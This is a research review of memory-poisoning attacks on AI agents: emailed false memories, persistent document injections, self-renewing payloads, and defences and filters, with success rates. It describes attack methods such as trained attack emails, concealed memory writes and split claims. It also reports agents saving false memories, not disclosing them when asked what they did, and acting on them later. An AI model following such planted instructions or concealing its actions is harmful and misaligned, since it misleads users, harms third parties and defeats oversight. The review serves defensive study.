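In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of this kind of attack. It introduced WhisperBench, a set of 108 test cases, and MemGhost, a method that uses a model trained offline to write the hostile emails. The researchers used 52 cases for training and the other 56 for testing. The simulated attacker could send only one email per case and received no feedback from the agent.

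Each case contained a false fact or preference that could harm the user's health, finances, computer security or daily work, or leave the user misinformed. A real mail server delivered the hostile email among harmless ones, and the agent fetched the messages with an ordinary mail tool. In a later session, the user made a normal request to which the false memory was relevant. The users and their mailboxes were fictional.

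An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal it to the user, and later behaved differently because of it. A reply revealed the attack if it warned about the email, repeated the false claim or mentioned saving something. This measure is stricter than most end-to-end success rates, which don't require the agent to keep the attack from the user.

The choice of cases favoured the attacker, however. The researchers began with 200 candidates and placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw's files, with GPT-5.4 as the model. They kept only the cases in which the memory changed the agent's behaviour, so they already knew that the final stage could work in every case for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. A careful attacker would also choose a claim likely to work, but the results don't apply to every false claim someone might want to plant.

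### Results with the user present and away

The researchers ran each case both in the background, during a scheduled check, and in the foreground, when a user asked for a summary of the inbox. The table shows the results for the two main combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Mode | Stored | Not revealed | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
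| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

In background runs, the attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases with GPT-5.4 and 40 of 56 with Sonnet 4.6. Either the model or the agent could account for the gap, because Zhang and colleagues ran Sonnet in a personal agent they had built with the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers. They did this because Anthropic restricts how outside agents can use its subscription logins.

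GPT-5.4 stored almost as many false memories in the foreground as in the background, but its foreground replies revealed more of them. Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer when a user was present. In both modes, it failed to reveal the attack at the same rate as it stored the memory, which suggests that it usually told the user about the email when it refused. Pulipaka and colleagues had also found that Claude often refused openly. However, when Sonnet did store a false memory in the background, it acted on the memory in 40 of 41 cases.

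The four other models had background success rates between 75.0% and 91.1%. Their foreground rates varied much more, from 21.4% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 76.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. MiniMax stored the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases, but its visible replies often included reasoning that should have stayed hidden, which revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that training agents to work more quietly may therefore make these writes harder to notice.

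The same emails also worked on two other personal agents, both running GPT-5.4. They succeeded in 80.4% of background cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes.

All these rates apply to emails that have reached the inbox. The study did not include spam filters, which would stop some of these emails. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual sender checks would not solve the problem, because they establish only whether a domain authorised the message. An attacker can pass them by registering a domain or using a compromised account. The researchers also did not follow the false memories over weeks of normal use, during which the agent might have rewritten or dropped some of them.

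### How hard it is to make an agent write a false memory

Gadgil and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, based on their own early attempts to make agents write to these files. They took the failures as a sign that the agents treat memory files as more privileged than other files. They mention the attempts only in a footnote and do not report how many they made.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five simple handwritten attacks, which helps explain the disagreement. Each asked the agent to save the false memory without mentioning it. All five scored 0% end to end with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and with Sonnet 4.6 on the Claude Code SDK, because neither model stored any of the false memories. Sonnet's replies also revealed the attempt every time. A researcher who tried only a few attacks like these would reasonably have concluded that getting an agent to store a false memory was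 hard.

Automated search did somewhat better. On a subset of 20 cases, the best search method succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 40% of background runs but still failed every time against Sonnet 4.6. MemGhost succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 71.4% of background cases.

Both findings can be right. The agents rejected crude requests to change their memory but did not resist a carefully prepared attack, so the privileged status that Gadgil and colleagues inferred is probably not a fixed barrier. However, they tested different models from those in the MemGhost study, and Zhang and colleagues left out Claude Opus because of the cost, so nobody has shown that MemGhost would work on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

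The simplest handwritten attack email succeeded in 78.6% of background runs with Grok 4.1 Fast and 25.0% with Sonnet 4.5, but in none with the newer Sonnet 4.6. The improvement was much smaller against MemGhost, whose success rate fell from 80.4% with Sonnet 4.5 to 71.4% with Sonnet 4.6.

### Three defences against the emails

Zhang and colleagues tested defences at three points. DataSentinel checks each incoming email for prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions in outside material. AgentDoG compares the full record of the agent's actions with the user's task.

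| Defence | Result against MemGhost |
|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Missed 91.6% of the attacks |
| Meta-SecAlign | Stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases |
| AgentDoG on OpenClaw | Missed 93.5% of the attacks |
| AgentDoG on the Claude Code SDK | Missed 40.4% of the attacks |

Meta-SecAlign prevented about half of the writes, the best result apart from AgentDoG's on the Claude Code SDK. But developers can't add it to GPT-5.4 or Claude, because it is a separate model. Its write rate of 49.07% matches 53 of 108 cases but no whole number out of 56. The test therefore appears to have included the cases used to train the attack, which may have made the defence look weaker than it would against new cases.

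A personal agent has good reason to save things from email, such as a new address or a changed appointment. A defence that looks for obviously suspicious actions can miss a false memory because saving it looks like ordinary record-keeping. Whether the saved memory is harmful depends on whether the claim is true and whether its sender had any right to change the agent's memory.

The three defences did not include OpenClaw's provenance records. These records might stop some of these attacks, but they would probably help less in the foreground, where text from an email can pass as the user's own.

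### When the user asks what the agent did

The researchers also tested the agent with a more cautious user, who asked it to report what it had checked and done. The next table compares these results with the normal foreground results.

| Agent and model | All three conditions met | False memory stored |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% → 1.8% | 94.6% → 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% → 3.6% | 92.9% → 87.5% |
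| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% → 19.6% | 92.9% → 94.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% → 23.2% | 51.8% → 33.9% |

On OpenClaw, the number of successful attacks fell from 42 to one. But GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 38 of the 56 cases, and the memory changed the agent's later behaviour in 27. These attacks counted as failures mainly because the agent's report revealed them. The report protects users who read it, recognise the problem and remove the false memory, but the study did not test whether people do this.

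The two Claude models disclosed less. In 11 cases with Sonnet 4.5 and 13 with Sonnet 4.6, the agent stored the false memory, did not mention it when asked what it had done, and later acted on it. A list of changed files produced by the harness would be more reliable, since it would not depend on the agent's answer.

Background runs remain a problem because no user is present to ask for a full report. A user could add that request to HEARTBEAT.md, but by default the harness would not send the report to any chat app.

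### What OpenClaw's maintainers advise

OpenClaw's maintainers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Their page *Prompt injection* warns that an email can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. It recommends a strong model as the first and easiest protection. For anything that could do serious damage, it recommends limits the model can't override, such as restrictions on tools, required approval for commands, and a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach on the computer.

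The document supports its advice on models by citing a public contest with 272,000 attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5. MemGhost succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 80.4% of background cases.

The two figures measure different things. The contest figure is an average over every attempt by a large crowd, including many with little chance of success, and the harmful actions it counted were not necessarily memory writes. MemGhost's emails all came from a model trained only to write such emails. OpenClaw warns that attackers who adapt to a defence have reached success rates above 80%. That warning is a better guide than the contest average for someone facing a determined attacker.

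OpenClaw recommends having a separate reader agent, with few or no tools, summarize untrusted emails for the main agent. Its Gmail integration already handles each message in its own session, but according to the document, the agent still has access to tools and files there. A reader that cannot write files cannot edit MEMORY.md, but its summary could still repeat a false claim that the main agent then saves, much as Bedrock's session summaries carried planted text into memory. A reader agent should therefore work better against hostile commands than against believable false facts.

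The advice is also inconsistent about small models. *Prompt injection* tells users not to let small or old models handle untrusted inboxes, but the heartbeat documentation suggests a cheaper model to reduce the cost of frequent runs and gives a very small one as its example. A user who follows that suggestion and also has the agent scan the inbox every half hour would be giving untrusted email to the kind of model that *Prompt injection* warns against.

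OpenClaw's documents also differ on whether an attack like MemGhost counts as a security flaw. A mirrored copy of OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports that involve only prompt injection, unless the attack also gets past a permission rule, a login check or the sandbox. It also excludes reports of attacks that require write access to files such as MEMORY.md. MemGhost doesn't need that access, because the agent does the writing, but it doesn't get past any of those barriers, so the policy would probably exclude it. A related table in OpenClaw's security documentation lists as a common mistake the assumption that prompt injection alone proves an attacker has bypassed authentication.

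OpenClaw's trust page, by contrast, lists malicious emails among the documented attack patterns and tells researchers that "Nothing is out of scope". This may mean that every OpenClaw product is covered, while the policy defines which kinds of report qualify. Even so, a researcher who found a new way to plant memories by email would get conflicting answers about whether to report it.

The exclusion is reasonable in some respects, since OpenClaw doesn't train the models and cannot fix their tendency to follow planted instructions, and an agent that uses only the tools its owner granted has not bypassed any control. The case is weaker for memory, because the harness decides which files load automatically and could stop a background run from editing them. That would block one route to persistence without solving prompt injection in general.

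For now, much of the responsibility for security falls on users. A case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes OpenClaw's built-in security controls as limited and advises users to be ready to add their own.

### Documents that leak information in later sessions

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested a similar attack in September using documents instead of emails. The user gave OpenClaw or Claude Code a document containing a quiz question and asked for the answer. The document also contained an instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain outsider to every new calendar event. In a later session, the user asked the agent to create an event, and the researchers checked whether it also invited the outsider. Other rules leaked information through emails, shared documents and forms.

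Both agents ran with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, so the Claude Code results do not measure Claude models. The average write rate was 73.7% on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. Once the rule was in memory, it caused a leak in a later session in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Multiplying the rates for each model gives a rough end-to-end success rate of 42% on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code. In the first session, the agents still answered between 81% and 93% of the quiz questions correctly, so a user who checked the answer would usually have had no reason for suspicion.

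Simple attacks can sometimes succeed, however. Huang and colleagues generated attacks with fixed rules instead of a trained attack model, yet OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash stored 75.6% of them. In the MemGhost study, the simplest handwritten email got the same model to store the false memory in fewer than 9% of cases. Huang's user handed the agent the document directly, while the MemGhost email was one of several in an inbox. Huang's attack also did not have to keep the memory write secret. How hard it is to get an agent to store an attack therefore depends on the task as well as the model and the attacker's preparation.

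OpenClaw also stored the rule more often when the document was plain text (99.4% of cases) than when it was a PDF (67.2%) or an image (54.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent needs an extra tool to open PDFs and images, which makes it more likely to label their contents as untrusted.

The researchers also tested a reminder, placed before and after the user's request, that told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without confirmation. In the calendar tests, this reduced the write rate for PDFs on OpenClaw from 53.3% to zero. The rate fell less for plain text, from 100% to 66.7%, and on Claude Code, from 96.7% to 84.4%.

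A similar reminder in the later session told the agent to ask before acting on a stored rule that might disclose information. It barely changed the leak rate, which stayed at 96.7% on Claude Code and fell from 97.8% to 96.7% on OpenClaw. The agents apparently no longer treated the rule as something that needed the user's approval. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes defending this stage by separating stored claims from trusted instructions.

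After five harmless interactions, the planted rules caused leaks less often than at the start in all eight combinations of agent and task, with declines of 3.3 to 36.7 percentage points. Calendar leaks on Claude Code fell only from 96.7% to 93.3%, whereas email leaks on OpenClaw fell from 36.7% to 10.0%. Huang and colleagues nonetheless report no consistent decline, and the rates did rise and fall in between.

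### Harm hidden behind a completed task

An agent with a poisoned memory can still complete its tasks, so a user may not notice the poisoning. *MemHarmBench*, published in November 2026, tested whether poisoned memories make agents visibly worse at their jobs. In one example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to be reimbursed, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The agent saves this as a rule. After the note is gone, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the agent produces a complete one that wrongly names Harbor Clearing.

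Wang and colleagues built 288 cases of this kind and ran them three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted rule came from outside content in 192 cases and from an instruction by a collaborator with few privileges in the other 96. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent followed the rule, whether it completed the user's task, and whether it acted abnormally, such as by looping or contradicting itself.

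In cases with outside content where the agent had saved the rule, it later made the attacker's choice 59.4% to 76.4% of the time, depending on the combination of agent and model. On average, 55.7% of these cases met all three conditions for hidden harm: the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no abnormal behaviour. The completion test ignored whether the attacked detail was correct, so a summary could count as complete even if it named the wrong company. A busy user who only checks that the summary has arrived and looks finished makes much the same judgement.

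These percentages exclude cases where the agent did not save the rule. Across all attempts with outside content, the agent saved the rule and later made the attacker's choice in 49.5% to 62.5% of cases. Even these rates overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the initial task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers prompted it once more if it didn't save the rule. In MemGhost, the user gave no such help, so its write rates are better evidence of how easily an outsider can write to an agent's memory.

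Altered settings were much harder to detect than wasted resources or disrupted operations. When the rule changed a protected setting in a maintenance plan, the agents adopted the attacker's value in 85.2% of cases, and 83.4% met all three conditions for hidden harm. Rules meant to waste resources or disrupt operations succeeded in 35.4% of cases and produced abnormal behaviour in 30.7%. Monitoring for loops and repeated failures would therefore catch some of the disruption but very few of the altered settings.

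Some attacks harmed people other than the agent's user. The saved rules made the agent add an unauthorised recipient to a message, alter a score in someone's review record, or send work to the wrong place. Once the agent had saved the rule, these attacks succeeded in 79.6% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.2% on Claude Code. The people affected may never have used the agent, and they have no way to ask what it did or look at its memory.

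The experiment measured the agents' decisions, and no money moved. Some of the effect in Claude Code may have come from saved data outside the memory files. GPT-5 judged the results and was also one of the tested models.

In a separate test on Claude Code, Wang and colleagues changed a field that stated which record a planted rule applied to. When the field did not match the record in the user's task, the agent saved the rule less often, by 20 percentage points with both GPT-5 and Gemini. But when the agent did save a mismatched rule, it still followed the rule later in 62.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 66.7% with Gemini.

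## How the design of the memory changes the attack

OpenClaw and Claude Code keep their memories in text files. Many other agents use a searchable store, and some stores rewrite each session into short facts or linked notes before saving it. The same planted text may therefore reach later sessions in one agent and get lost in another, even if both agents run the same model. Two benchmarks from 2026, XSPI-Bench and *MemoryDojo*, track planted text through an agent's memory to show where it gets lost.

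### Multiplying the three rates

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench to test cross-session stored prompt injection (XSPI). Its 486 cases cover online shopping, travel and finance, and run on an agent modelled on OpenClaw that has a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. In each case, the agent receives a hostile request and may save something from it. The researchers then discard the conversation and start a new session that keeps only the saved state. In the new session, the user makes a harmless request.

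Suppose that *N* attempts lead to *W* stored payloads, that *R* of those reload in the later session, and that *A* of those change what the agent does. The end-to-end success rate is then the product of the write rate, the reload rate and the activation rate:

*A*/*N* = (*W*/*N*) × (*R*/*W*) × (*A*/*R*)

In the shopping cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored the payload in 97.5% of attempts. The stored payload reached the later session 98.7% of the time, and once there it changed the agent's behaviour 68.8% of the time. The end-to-end success rate is the product of these three rates, 66.2%.

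| Model, shopping cases | Write rate | Reload rate | Activation rate | End-to-end success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B have fairly similar end-to-end rates for opposite reasons. GLM-5.1 stored little more than a third of the payloads but acted on every one it reloaded, so a developer who relies on it has almost no protection once something hostile is in the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found much the same with Claude. Llama-3.1-8B stored nearly all the payloads but acted on about 40% of those it reloaded. It is a small model, so it may have failed to act on some of them through lack of skill rather than caution.

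Across all models and subjects, the average end-to-end rate was 41.9%. Agents openly refused in 71.3% of the cases where they failed to store a payload.

### Always-loaded and searchable memory

The agent in XSPI-Bench could save text in three places. A payload saved in a place that the harness always loaded was in the context of every later session, but one that the agent had to fetch was reloaded only about half the time. In 79.4% of all reload failures, the agent had not run a search.

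An agent that seldom searches its memory gets this protection, but it also misses the memories its user wanted it to have. The protection disappears if another component searches the memory instead, as in the main tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where a separate model chose which memories to load.

### False facts, actions and preferences

The type of content the attacker planted affected the success rate even more than where the agent saved it. False facts succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, changes to the agent's actions in 35.5%, and false preferences in 6.8%.

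Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to how much authority each kind of content needs. An agent can accept a false fact as background knowledge, but a false preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses to choose. If the office manager asks for the cheapest envelopes, a planted preference for Pinebrook Paper has to compete with price. Existing criteria were also the main reason payloads failed after reloading, accounting for 52.7% of those failures.

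The 6.8% applies to constrained choices like these. Hagar's election questions gave the models more freedom, and a stated preference for a news outlet had a large effect there. Even in XSPI-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed false preferences in 41.2% of the finance cases, although this figure varied widely between repetitions. The marketing prompts Microsoft collected tend to describe a company as a trusted source, which is closer to a false fact than a preference.

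### Four filters that miss most payloads

Xie and colleagues tried four freely available filters both in the session when the hostile text arrived and in the later session, where they tested only payloads that the agent had stored and reloaded.

On arrival, PIGuard detected 14.8% of the payloads, while Llama Guard 3 and two versions of Prompt Guard each detected at most 3.7%. In the later session, when the payloads were back in the context, PIGuard detected 36.2%, the first version of Prompt Guard detected 15.3%, and the other two filters detected 0.4% each. Most such filters look for signs of an attack in the text, which a false fact may not contain.

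A separate experiment in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters tested, detected 84.4% of payloads that contained recognisable signs of an attack, such as an explicit instruction, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its overall detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

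### Following one poisoned tool result

XSPI-Bench ends after the second session. *MemoryDojo* follows an agent through sequences of 3 to 60 sessions and compares five memory systems. Its 155 sequences consist of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Most of the tests use GPT-5.6 Luna.

The five systems store and return text differently:

- A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes.
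- Graphiti turns sessions into a network of people, things and the relations between them.
- Mem0 extracts short facts.
- Memora extracts facts too, but can also return the original session behind a fact.
- Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that is always in the context.

The researchers add a payload to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The attacker wants the agent to send $10 to a particular account in the banking tasks and to recommend a particular hotel in the travel tasks.

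After the poisoned session, a language model inspects the memory for the payload and records whether it survived word for word, as a paraphrase, or only in part. In each later session, the benchmark checks whether the text returned from memory contains the payload and whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. It also compares the memory before and after the poisoned session to show which entries carried the payload originally and which picked it up later.

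This tracing revealed a difference between A-MEM and Graphiti that inspecting their stores would have missed. When the tasks in a sequence all came from one subject, both systems stored about 98% of the basic payloads, but A-MEM returned the poison in 89.8% of later sessions and Graphiti in 33.4%. In one banking run, Graphiti had kept the payload word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only facts from the network, which did not include the payload. The attack affected 21.0% of later tasks with A-MEM and 7.8% with Graphiti.

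A payload can also spread to new entries. If the agent reloads the payload and makes the $10 transfer, the record of that session also goes into memory. *MemoryDojo* leaves the reloaded memories out of this record, so the new copies came from the rest of the session, such as the agent's messages and actions. An agent that saved everything in its context might spread the payload faster.

After the researchers tuned the payloads to each memory system, 20% to 53% of the sessions that reloaded poison contained both an original entry and a copy. *MemoryDojo* suggests that several matching entries can make a hostile instruction look like an established requirement. Copies also make the memory harder to clean. With Graphiti, 17.5% of the sessions that reloaded poison contained copies but no original entry, so deleting only the entries from the poisoned session would not have protected them.

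### Letta before and after fifty ordinary sessions

An agent's memory is empty for new users, but for most regular users it already contains information from earlier use. *MemoryDojo* therefore ran 31 mixed sequences of tasks twice, once from an empty memory and once after about 50 ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant. It tested each sequence with four attack goals, for 124 runs for each memory system.

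| Memory system | Later sessions that reloaded poison, empty start → after history | Later tasks affected, empty start → after history | Runs affected at least once, empty start → after history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
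| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The ordinary conversations hardly changed how often the systems stored the payload, but they reduced how often the systems retrieved it, because it had to compete with more entries.

Letta had the highest share of affected tasks when its memory store was new, but none when the attack came after 50 ordinary conversations. Its core memory, which the harness supplies in every session, probably explains both results. In a new store, the payload could get into the core memory. The attack then still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while its effect faded in the other four systems. After 50 ordinary conversations, the core memory already had other content, which *MemoryDojo* suggests influenced what Letta promoted to the core and how it summarised new material. Letta still stored the payload in 96% of runs, but apparently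 seldom in the core memory.

Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers moved the poisoned result from the first session to the middle of the single-subject sequences, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% with Letta. With Mem0, which has no core memory, the share rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%.

Even when the payload was always loaded, the agent acted on it far more often in tasks on the attacker's chosen subject than in other tasks. In the runs that started with an empty memory, Letta returned the poison at similar rates in both (57.8% and 55.0%), but the agent carried out the attack in 38.1% of tasks on the subject and 6.4% of the others.

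Letta's zero result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that Letta will resist other attacks. The researchers had tuned their payloads on agents with fresh memories, so an attacker who prepared for a full core memory might do better. Letta's users are also exposed in their first sessions, when the core memory is still nearly empty.

For the other systems, the share of affected tasks understates the danger, because an attacker who wants a bank transfer needs to affect only one task. With Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks after the ordinary conversations, but 45.2% of runs included at least one affected task.

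### MINJA and the argument about ordinary memories

Before *MemoryDojo* appeared, researchers disagreed about the effect of ordinary memories. The dispute began with MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that uses one shared memory for all its users. The attacker only sends requests, which lead the agent to save misleading records of its own work. In a hospital, for example, these records could make the agent look up the wrong patient whenever someone asks about a certain person.

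Tests with GPT-4 and GPT-4o covered health records, shopping and exam questions. On average, the agent produced the record the attacker wanted in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later requests about the targeted person or item went wrong. The share of requests that went wrong ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for swapped products.

In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions were idealised. They rebuilt the hospital attack for one pair of patients. Starting from an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. With six ordinary memories in the store, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and zero. They concluded that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system, which could hold millions of records.

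Ordinary memories can weaken the attack, but the original tests were less idealised than the objection implies. Dong and colleagues had already mixed 30 or 50 ordinary requests in with the attacker's. When they raised the number from 25 to 100 in a further test, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but stayed above 80% on another set and in the shopping tests. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and similar, so the genuine records compete more closely with the false ones.

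Sunil and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with two hostile requests instead of the 10 or 15 that MINJA used for each target. Their agent searched its memory for similar spelling, whereas Dong's agents compared meaning. The attack's success also depended on how many memories the agent retrieved. When it retrieved ten instead of three, the attack succeeded in 38% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 27.3% with Llama, even though the ordinary memories were still there.

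More recent tests suggest that a large store is not enough protection. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested attacks on 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, all running GPT-5.4. An adapted version of MINJA succeeded end to end in 48.2% of cases. The paper's own tuned attack succeeded in 73.4%, and still worked in 59% to 69% of cases when the store held 3,000 ordinary memories.

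That result seems to contradict the low rates in *MemoryDojo* because the two experiments measured different things. Zang and colleagues tested later requests on the subject the attacker had chosen, while *MemoryDojo* counted every later task, including many on other subjects. Thousands of memories about holidays and recipes do little to keep an agent from finding a false claim about a supplier when someone asks about suppliers. In the January experiment, the two memories about the targeted patient may therefore have mattered more than the four unrelated ones.

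MINJA's other limit is that it needs a memory shared between users. An agent that learns from all the staff in a hospital or company could plausibly have one, but most personal assistants keep each user's memories separate. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. However, an attacker with that access can already read the victim's data and give the agent orders, so the memory attack adds less.

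### Memories that rewrite what they store

Rewriting text before saving it can also weaken a payload. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten models with three kinds of memory store. Agents that saved passages intact were the most vulnerable. Summarised notes carried less of the attack into later sessions, and stores that broke the text into separate facts carried the least. Without defences, however, poisoned memories led every model to give the attacker's intended answer in more than half of cases, ranging from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5.

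When a memory system rewrites text before saving it, it can remove the words that would have matched a later request. When Zang and colleagues put hostile text straight into four memory systems, later searches found it 93.1% of the time. The figure fell to 77.9% when the systems first processed the text in their usual way. In the same experiments, changes meant to make a payload easier to find also lowered the rate at which the agent saved it, from 59.4% to 47.3%. An attacker therefore has to write a single piece of text that the agent will save, that survives rewriting, and that later searches will find.

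How much rewriting helps depends on the model that does it. In *MemoryDojo*, Mem0 with GPT-5.6 Luna stored 60.8% of the basic payloads, far fewer than the other four systems, but 77.4% of the tuned ones. With DeepSeek or GLM models, it stored more than 90% of the tuned payloads. In the Bedrock demonstration, the attacker targeted the summarizing model.

Rewriting each entry separately can also miss harm that depends on several entries together. Gao and colleagues divided some false claims among memories that each looked harmless. These attacks work only if a later search returns the necessary pieces together, yet they succeeded in 51.7% of cases, compared with 45.4% for a single openly harmful entry. Entries that mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report, succeeded in 76.7% of cases. A check on each new entry would be unlikely to reject either kind.

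### Payloads that renew themselves

Some agents remember only their most recent history and drop the oldest text as new text arrives, so a planted instruction should disappear within a few sessions. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a payload that avoids this by telling the agent to revisit the attacker's web page before each action. Every visit put a fresh copy in the memory. Ordinary injections were gone once the memory filled up, but the self-renewing payload was still there in every one of more than 20 later rounds.

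This method gives up one advantage of memory poisoning because it needs the attacker's page to stay online. If the site disappears or the agent loses web access, the renewal stops. The repeated visits also leave a trail that a network administrator could notice, whereas a false note in MEMORY.md creates no network traffic.

With a searchable memory, the payload persisted because the agent saved many copies of it. Yang and colleagues used a store of 3,000 entries and gave the agent 300 tasks that led it to the hostile page. The agent saved about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When it retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were malicious. Few real users would send an agent to the same hostile site 300 times, so this part of the experiment is closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

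The memory's format again made a large difference. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when it saved reflections on its experience or refined lessons from it. Yang and colleagues do not accept this as a defence, because even at 15% the agent can turn an attacker's command into a permanent rule. They are right about the risk, but changing the format cut the success rate at least fivefold, while the three prompts they tried, which told the agent how to treat outside text, lowered it by only 10 to 15 percentage points.

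In September 2026, Zang and colleagues measured an end-to-end success rate of 18.7% for the same attack with GPT-5.4. The attack failed mostly at the storage step, because the agents saved the payload in only 23.1% of cases.

An agent may also reinforce a payload without revisiting the attacker's page. The personal agent Hermes can turn a completed task into a reusable procedure and revise it after each use. Dash and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets a step into the procedure, every error-free run will seem to confirm that step, and later steps may come to depend on it. Hermes saved such procedures in 58.3% of their tests and later followed 61.7% of those it had saved. Dash and colleagues did not measure whether repeated use made the attacker's step harder to remove.

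### Agents that save too readily

The procedures were part of MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases that Dash and colleagues used to compare Hermes with OpenClaw. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default instructions and memory settings. Hermes stored the payload in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once the payload was in memory, Hermes acted on it in a later session 64.7% of the time, compared with 17.4% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of roughly 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

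Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in storage to Hermes's broader instructions about what to save. Hermes also condenses its memory whenever it reaches 2,200 characters, which happens often, and each time the model reassesses what is important. Attackers who simply repeated a claim got it stored in 85.2% of cases on Hermes and 45.1% on OpenClaw.

The gap was widest for false information that contained no instruction, such as a network guide that described entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure. Hermes stored 64.5% of such claims, and OpenClaw stored 8.3%. Both agents had vague rules about keeping useful information, but OpenClaw applied its rule more sparingly.

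How each agent loads its memory explains much of the difference in later behaviour. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, MEMORY.md loads automatically in the user's main session, so their description fits the daily notes better. The 17.4% might therefore understate the effect of a payload that reached MEMORY.md.

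Dash and colleagues conclude that saving memories freely and reloading them automatically makes an agent better at long tasks but also easier to poison. However, their evidence comes from only two agents and one model, and in many cases the agent received the hostile text in a labelled block instead of fetching it with a tool.

The MemGhost emails produced a different ranking, succeeding slightly more often on OpenClaw than on Hermes. The selection of cases favoured the attack on OpenClaw, but OpenClaw also stored nearly all the false memories, so its tendency to save less did little to stop emails that a trained model had written to plant them.

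## Checking, reviewing and cleaning memory

Hermes and OpenClaw differ in how readily they save entries to memory. A developer can make any agent more selective by checking entries before it saves them. Other checks happen later, when a session loads an entry or someone discovers it is false. All these checks can make memory less useful, so the two main studies of these defences also measured how well the agents did ordinary work.

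### The GhostWriter attack

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents an attack, GhostWriter, and a defence, AM-Sentry. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email or calendar invitation to someone whose AI assistant handles their mail. In one example, the email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

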